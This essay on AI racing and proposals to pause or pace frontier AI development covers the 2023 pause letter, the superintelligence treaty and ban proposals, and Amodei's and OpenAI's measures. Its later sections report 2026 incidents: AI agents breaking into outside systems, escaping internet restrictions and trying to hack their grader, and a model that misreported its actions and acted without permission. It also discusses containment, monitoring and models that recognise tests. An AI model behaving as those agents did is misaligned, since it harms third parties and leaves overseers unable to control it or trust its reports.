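Much of the case for building first assumes that the winner gains a permanent advantage. Scott Alexander questioned this in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. He pointed out that Edison's early lead in electricity didn't leave his descendants ruling the world, and that countries that were late to cars now have them. He thought AI would be different only in a hard takeoff, when a lead of a few months might become permanent overnight. But he argued that nobody would then have time to correct the AI, so the winner probably wouldn't control it. He would want a particular company to win only if it had worked out how to align AI and couldn't persuade everyone else to use its method.

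People who favour racing often mean a race between countries, usually the United States and China. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for racing before arguing against it. That case assumes that AGI is possible soon, that whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, that who wins matters greatly for other countries' security, and that some rival is racing or soon will be. Supporters add that early AGI would bring benefits sooner, and that slowing down would also slow alignment research.

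The paper represents this as a game between two countries and then revises the payoffs. The numbers show only which outcomes a country prefers.

| Outcome for one country | As supporters of racing see it | After the revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 |

The middle column is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither raced.

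Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a race between two countries is much more dangerous than its supporters admit, and therefore less worthwhile. Alignment would prevent an AI from seizing power by itself, but it wouldn't stop a government from misusing an obedient AI, or a frightened rival from starting a war to avoid losing. Laws and treaties would help with those dangers, but a race leaves less time to make them. A race also makes safety research less useful, because researchers have less time to learn from each generation of AI, and there is little point in a test that reveals a dangerous model if nobody can risk stopping.

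Winning the race may not bring domination, which reduces the value of racing alone. A country might need to be many steps ahead to dominate, and its rivals could steal its models, sabotage its data centres or even bomb them. An intelligence explosion could create a larger lead, but would also make it more likely that no human controlled the result. Companies can't bomb each other, but their lead can shrink when staff move to rivals and take ideas with them.

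Under the revised numbers, a country that takes its rival's decision as given never does worse by racing. Racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back (3 against 3) and better if the rival races (1 against 0). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mainly answer that a country can influence its rival's decision. They argue that a country that races frightens its rival into racing too, while one that holds back can offer cooperation, which they expect to bring further benefits, or threaten consequences.

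Suppose that if one country races, its rival certainly will too, so racing is worth 1. If the country holds back, its rival still races with probability *p*, and holding back is worth 3(1 − *p*). That is more than 1 as long as *p* is below two thirds, so a country should hold back unless it thinks its rival is quite likely to race regardless. The payoffs are rough, and the two-thirds figure depends on them, but the general point doesn't depend on their exact values.

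In July 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum didn't think countries were racing to AGI yet, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI and researchers still moved freely between leading laboratories and countries. That made it easier to argue that a country trying to win a race would start one. They take no position on what a country should do if it is certain its rival will race regardless.

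Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that companies and countries already moving fast may be racing for something that isn't worth winning. She imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, although nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. The other cities' haste doesn't give any city a reason to want the biggest horse.

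These arguments against racing are weakest when a careless rival is close to building something that nobody could undo, every attempt to stop it has failed, and a second group has good evidence that its own AI would be safer. One commenter on Wei Dai's post similarly argued that nobody should build AGI, but that if someone is going to anyway, it might be right to build it first, provided one really knows how to align it. Wei Dai refused to endorse even this, because people tend to see themselves as good and careful and others as evil and reckless. OpenAI's founders, for example, thought they would be safer than Google before they had hired any researchers.

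Suppose an existing company has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, and a new one would have only a 10% chance if it won. Suppose also that the extra competition makes the existing company hurry, which raises its risk to 40%. The newcomer then reduces the overall danger only if it has more than a one in three chance of winning. If its founders have underestimated their own risk and it is really 20%, the newcomer needs more than a one in two chance.

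## Turning safety first into a rule for all developers

A developer who slows down for safety can lose to one who doesn't, so a rule that slows everyone is an obvious remedy. Yudkowsky rejected it in 2001 because he thought nobody could enforce it, and for years his institute only advised people to put more effort into safety research than into capabilities research. Since 2023, campaigners, scientists and eventually the heads of AI companies have proposed conditions on building AI. They disagree about what to stop, how long to stop it, and what must happen before work resumes.

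### From a six-month pause to a ban

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with more than 31,000 signatures, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Other AI development would continue. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies couldn't arrange a pause quickly. During the pause, companies and outside experts would write shared safety rules strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

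The signatories also wrote that people should develop powerful AI only once they are confident that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable. That is close to the safety-first view, but six months is an arbitrary time in which to reach such confidence, and asking for a pause of "at least" that long left open what would happen afterward. No leading company paused, so that question never had to be settled.

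In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI went much further and called for an international treaty to stop all work towards superintelligence. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods and understanding would kill everyone. Inspectors would monitor the world's advanced AI chips, and anyone outside the monitoring system could own very few, perhaps no more than eight of the best chips of 2024. Governments would outlaw research into more efficient AI methods and be ready to destroy a secret data centre if everything else failed.

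In 2001 Yudkowsky expected a ban to leave AI to a lone hacker in a basement. Frontier models now need many thousands of specialised chips that very few companies can make, so inspectors could look for the chips. Better methods would reduce the number of chips a hidden project needs and could eventually let a lone hacker build AI, so the proposed treaty covers research as well as hardware.

The Statement on Superintelligence followed on 22 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the one-sentence statement in full. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and control it, and "strong public buy-in". About 134,000 people have signed. One of them, writing in Asia Times, stressed that the statement called for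 a global ban, not a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023. A conditional ban can also be temporary, but it lasts until its conditions are met, however long that takes.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter from employees of AI companies, is much milder. Its signatories wrote that capabilities might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who strongly supports the request, points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that it concerns preparing for future coordination, not the present pace of development.

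| Text | What it would stop | For how long | What would lift the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Shared safety rules, though the letter does not make them a firm condition |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's book, September 2025 | All work towards superintelligence, including research into more efficient methods | No set limit | A very different understanding of AI |
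| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Until people meet both conditions | Scientific consensus and public support |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing yet | No set period | No restriction to lift |

The employees asked for the least, but every other proposal in the table depends on the tools they want, because nobody can enforce a limit on AI development without seeing who has exceeded it. People who want a ban can therefore support the letter, as can people who only want to be able to slow or stop development if necessary.

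### Who would judge the two conditions

The 2025 statement comes closest to turning the safety-first view into a rule, but it names nobody to decide when the ban should end.

Scientific consensus is hard to use as a legal test. Somebody would have to choose the scientists, and those who know the most about frontier systems often work for the companies that build them. Somebody would also have to define "broad" consensus. If lifting the ban required agreement from 90% of experts, any 11% could keep it in place indefinitely, but if it required 60%, developers could go ahead even if four experts in ten expected them to fail.

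The experts would also be predicting the outcome of something nobody has done before. A drug company can test a medicine on a few hundred volunteers, but the harm from a superintelligence that escaped control wouldn't be confined to a test group. The experts would have to base their agreement on theory, experiments with weaker systems, and a good argument that the results carry over to stronger ones. Researchers have disagreed about whether such results carry over since Wang and Muehlhauser debated the question in 2012.

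Polls show public support for waiting. Greg Colbourn, commenting on *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), plex's forum post announcing the statement, quoted a survey in which 64% of respondents opposed developing superhuman AI before someone proves it safe and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. These answers are evidence of support for imposing a ban, but they can't show how the public would judge a particular system years later, after hearing that scientists considered it safe.

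Some people who accept the scientific condition object to the public one. In an online discussion of the statement, one reader said he would happily have signed if it had contained only the scientific condition. He said many people had once opposed good things such as the smallpox vaccine and seatbelt laws, and he doubted that polls or referendums were a good way to make a critical decision. Another reader replied that "buy-in" only requires some way for humanity to have a collective say, which doesn't have to be a referendum.

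The objection is weaker for superintelligence than for seatbelts. A country that makes a mistake about seatbelts can change the law, and its neighbours don't have to copy it, whereas one superintelligence could affect everyone permanently. This is a good reason to require consent as well as safety. It also makes consent harder to get, because the people affected live in every country, and the signatories did not say whether a majority of Americans, or of anyone else, could consent for everyone else.

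### Tegmark's two camps

Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, started that discussion with *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025). He divides people concerned about AI safety into two camps. One wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members think superintelligence is inevitable because of capitalism, weak regulation or competition with China, so they want their own company or country to build it first. The other camp opposes the race because superintelligence might be uncontrollable, wipe people out or leave them powerless.

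Tegmark thought the 2025 statement conveniently separated the camps. The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had signed a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction from AI. None of the chief executives of the American frontier companies signed the 2025 statement, though Tegmark had personally invited them to.

But people had other reasons for not signing. One commenter who works at OpenAI wanted thoughtful regulation but thought the statement too vague to turn into good law. An employee of a leading company told Tegmark that he would have signed if he hadn't feared for his career. Tegmark suggested that employees promise to sign if a certain number of colleagues did too, so that nobody had to go first.

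Several readers thought the division would polarise the community further. One added that it hides the difference between people who never want superintelligence and people who want it once it is safe. Others replied that both groups currently want to halt the race and can disagree about the rest later. That is true while there is no ban, but the alliance would probably break up at once if scientists ever agreed that they could build superintelligence safely.

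Another reader proposed dividing people by what they think is possible. Some work on making superintelligence safe because they doubt anyone will stop the race, while others try to stop the race because they doubt anyone can make superintelligence safe under time pressure. This better describes people who do both. One commenter had wanted to build AI "before someone evil" did, but gave that up after realising how hard alignment was. They expected a ban to fail, so they still looked for methods the racing companies could use, but they supported a ban in case it succeeded.

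Tegmark also observed that the racing camp tended to prefer voluntary commitments, while its opponents wanted binding standards like those for medicines. That was a fair description in 2025, but by late 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking for a law that would let a regulator block training runs.

### Objections to a pause

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the usual objection to pausing, that no company can risk stopping alone. This is a reason for a pause to include everyone, as the 2023 signatories wanted, rather than a reason not to pause. *Coordinated Pausing* describes one way to do this. When a developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers also stop similar work, so the company that reports the result doesn't have to stop alone. Developers resume only after taking adequate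 precautions.

A rule for everyone could still slow careful developers more than careless ones, because careful developers would follow its intent while others would look for the easiest way to comply. A limit on something inspectors can measure, such as the size of a training run, makes this harder than a duty to be careful does.

Another objection is that unused computing power builds up during a pause. Suppose the largest training run normally triples in size every year, and governments forbid larger runs for two years while factories keep making chips. The first run after the pause could be nine times as large as the last one before it (3 × 3). Safety researchers would have gained two years, but would then face a much more capable model without having studied any models in between.

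Governments could reduce the jump by raising the limit gradually, for example by allowing training runs to triple in size once a year after the pause. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for training. Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty would restrict chips and research as well as training. The pause proposed in 2023 included no protection against a jump, though the safety rules to be written during it could have added one.

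Enforcement between countries is harder. One of Tegmark's critics complained that Yudkowsky and Soares had left readers to work out a treaty far broader than any that exists, while Russia was at war in Europe and China was threatening an American ally. The critic would have taken a narrower agreement more seriously, such as New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons. The commenter from OpenAI expected a ban to push companies or countries to develop AI in secret, which would make the AI's safety harder to check.

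Another reader suggested the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, as a better model than a drug regulator. Inspectors could probably find a very large data centre, since it uses as much electricity as a city. They would find it harder to detect a stolen model running on ordinary servers, or a modest project using methods invented after the treaty. A ban is therefore likely to be easiest to enforce in its first few years, so it would be more useful for delaying superintelligence than for preventing it forever.

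Critics also say there is no agreed definition of superintelligence or way to tell work on it from other AI research. Tegmark answers that experts and legislators can settle the wording once there is political will for a ban, as they have for other prohibitions. That is a good defence of a one-sentence petition, but lawmakers usually define an offence by looking at clear cases, which this ban is meant to prevent. A workable law would need some measurable warning sign that appears before superintelligence does.

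OpenAI suggested one in November 2026. It proposed setting thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. If it gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the pieces that come next, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

For example, if a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three correct pieces, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. A perfect predictor would score 1, so lower scores are better.

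Perplexity is easy to calculate but hard to use in a law. According to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is difficult to compare between companies and misses the gains models make by reasoning step by step before they answer. A model could become much more dangerous through better reasoning or tools while its perplexity stayed the same. OpenAI also measured its published scores on its own private code, so outsiders can't check them.

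### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

One of Tegmark's commenters argued that agreement might work without law, and cited the 1975 "Asilomar moratorium" on recombinant DNA research. The moratorium began in July 1974, when the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked other scientists to postpone certain experiments, including giving bacteria new genes for antibiotic resistance and inserting DNA from tumour viruses. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with rules that matched each kind of experiment to a level of containment. The rules still excluded the most dangerous experiments.

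The 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments is the best precedent for the 2023 letter. Scientists stopped before anyone had been hurt, wrote safety rules, and started again about seven months later. They resumed without proof that the research was safe, but they estimated how dangerous each experiment was and required stronger containment for the more dangerous ones. That is closer to what AI companies now say they do than to what Yudkowsky and Soares want.

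The comparison fails in several ways. Most of the biologists worked in universities and depended on public grants. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines that its grant holders had to follow, so scientists had a financial reason to comply even without a law. AI companies have their own money and lose sales when they pause development. Berg's group could postpone their own experiments, but the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* don't decide what their companies train.

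The biologists also knew fairly well how to contain bacteria. They could work in sealed cabinets and use weakened strains that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. In 2026 AI companies found that they could not rely on their own containment.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the agents acted as a "fanatically devoted collective", attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

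At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In September, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Webtekno reported that this incident exposed users' images and that OpenAI's agents had also entered government websites without permission.

These incidents all happened before the companies had released the models involved or in tests that didn't involve customers. Safety checks required only before release would have come too late. The incidents also weaken the distinction between building an AI and switching it on, which mattered in the early debate. Today's developers improve a model by letting it act, often with tools, so they have to switch it on many times before they finish building it.

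OpenAI responded by pausing some of its work. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that in August the company paused part of its frontier training and moved staff to safety work. In September, after the incident with the chatbot, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. By the end of November it was unclear whether the pause was still in force.

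OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had scored worse on alignment tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The new model did not always tell users honestly what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead without asking permission. OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training. The company had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, so customers had not been waiting long for a new model.

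### Amodei's case for pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, Amodei argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he thought researchers could learn so much from current models that an extra year or two might greatly reduce the danger.

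Wang used the need to study early systems as a reason to reject a slowdown. Amodei uses it to support one, now that those systems exist. This is a good argument for slowing down in 2026, but a less convincing criticism of the 2023 letter, whose signatories wanted to spend the time on auditing, oversight and shared rules. Companies could have started that work with GPT-4, and might then have had better containment by the summer of 2026.

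Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, so far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI soon did the same. Six researchers from METR, the testing organisation, have had access to new Claude models since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Zvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators everything employees can see, because they want to protect trade secrets.

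On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for a law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on the speed of self-improvement, and the pace of frontier development. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a regulator could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The regulator could also stop companies from training models above certain levels of capability unless their safety measures had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a limit on computing power, but did not say what the levels should be.

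Amodei suggested a speed limit under which a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait and may lengthen it.

The difference matters most if AI development becomes very fast. Suppose each new model does most of the work of building its successor. A 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four. Frontier companies currently release major models every few months, so a 14-day wait would barely slow them today. In the faster scenario, it would prevent an overnight explosion in AI capabilities but still allow far more generations a year than people could study properly. Developers could also keep working with their older models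 during the wait.

Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and described these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic had released two new frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier in November, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a report on the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

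Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Zvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks safe development is possible, or how Anthropic would find out that it wasn't. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause by everyone, including China. Amodei's answer would help show whether he opposes a pause because he worries about losing a race or because he believes nobody needs to stop.

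### Safety cases at OpenAI

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases. The developer has to show why the system is acceptable before releasing it, rather than releasing it unless somebody else finds a problem.

On 29 September OpenAI proposed applying the idea to the reinforcement-learning stage of training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three kinds of protection:

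- **Alignment:** developers clean up the training tasks and avoid rewarding a model for cheating. They also track whether it can tell that it is being tested, and stop at set limits.
- **Containment:** developers repeatedly use strong models to attack their own sandboxes, the closed environments in which they train AI, and repair any gaps.
- **Monitoring:** an automatic system watches the agents, alerts a person and can pause a run before it does harm. Developers store the records where nobody can alter them.

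This could require developers to meet a safety requirement before each further round of training. However, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would struggle to make them as rigorous as those in aviation. Unlike aircraft engineers, who know how a wing fails, AI developers keep finding new kinds of behaviour as their models improve.

By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company also says it trains frontier models without live internet access because it can't yet rely on their alignment to prevent harm. So OpenAI builds models before it has made them safe and relies on containment in the meantime. A committee of its foundation's board oversees the decisions, but OpenAI does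 not describe an outside body that could overrule it.

OpenAI has been stricter about fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without people. In a September post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, it said developers should not pursue this "unless and until it can be done safely". On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman extended the idea to superintelligence. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they would rather never build it than give up humanity's control over its own future. They want every developer to show it has sufficient safeguards before passing each new level of capability.

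Those sentences could have come from MIRI, but Altman and Brockman also wrote that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI, as The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports. They did not propose anyone to enforce the limits. They complained that the September pause was a real competitive disadvantage and that OpenAI often doesn't know whether its rivals follow similar standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, which might help, but companies would still be setting their own rules.

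### What governments have done

The US government has blocked AI models while refusing to slow the industry. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. The government can evidently hold back a frontier model, but it acted because of what other people could do with these models, not because it doubted that their developers could control them.

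Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Donald Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Trump and six technology companies did sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, which covers internal controls and outside auditors but is voluntary. The US and Chinese governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which could help them respond to an accident but doesn't limit what either country builds.

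Other American politicians want more. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI laws blamed companies for rushing to build highly capable systems "before solving problems of alignment and safety". They wrote that a coordinated slowdown was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, which makes a federal law more likely, though Trump could veto it.

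### Waiting for a date or for a result

A restriction puts safety before building only if building can't resume until the safety work is finished. Anthropic's 14-day wait and the six-week delay both give safety researchers more time, but neither meets this test. The 14-day wait ends on schedule whatever anyone has learned. Anthropic may extend the six-week delay, but it has not published a result that it must achieve before training begins.

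OpenAI's September pause was closer to a safety-first rule, because the company made resuming conditional on new safeguards. This resembles the rule Yudkowsky adopted for himself in 2002, that a builder who isn't ready should not go ahead. But OpenAI still decided for itself when it was ready, and the safeguards were meant to stop agents from escaping during training, a much smaller problem than aligning a superintelligence. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra put safety before releasing the model, but not before building it.

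Amodei's proposed law would go furthest, because it would let a regulator block a training run until the developer improved its safety measures. Its effect would depend on the thresholds the regulator set, and companies would carry on as before if these were too high for any planned model to reach.

Yudkowsky and Soares would stop work towards superintelligence until people understand how to make it safe. Even a strict version of Amodei's approach would let companies continue one model at a time, as long as each was safe enough to justify the next. That works if problems show up in a model that people can still control, as they did at OpenAI in July, but not if a model passes every test because it recognises the tests, and is too capable to stop by the time anyone notices.

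None of these proposals had become law by the end of November 2026. Unless Anthropic extends its delay, it will begin training its next model in January, the month the new Congress first meets.
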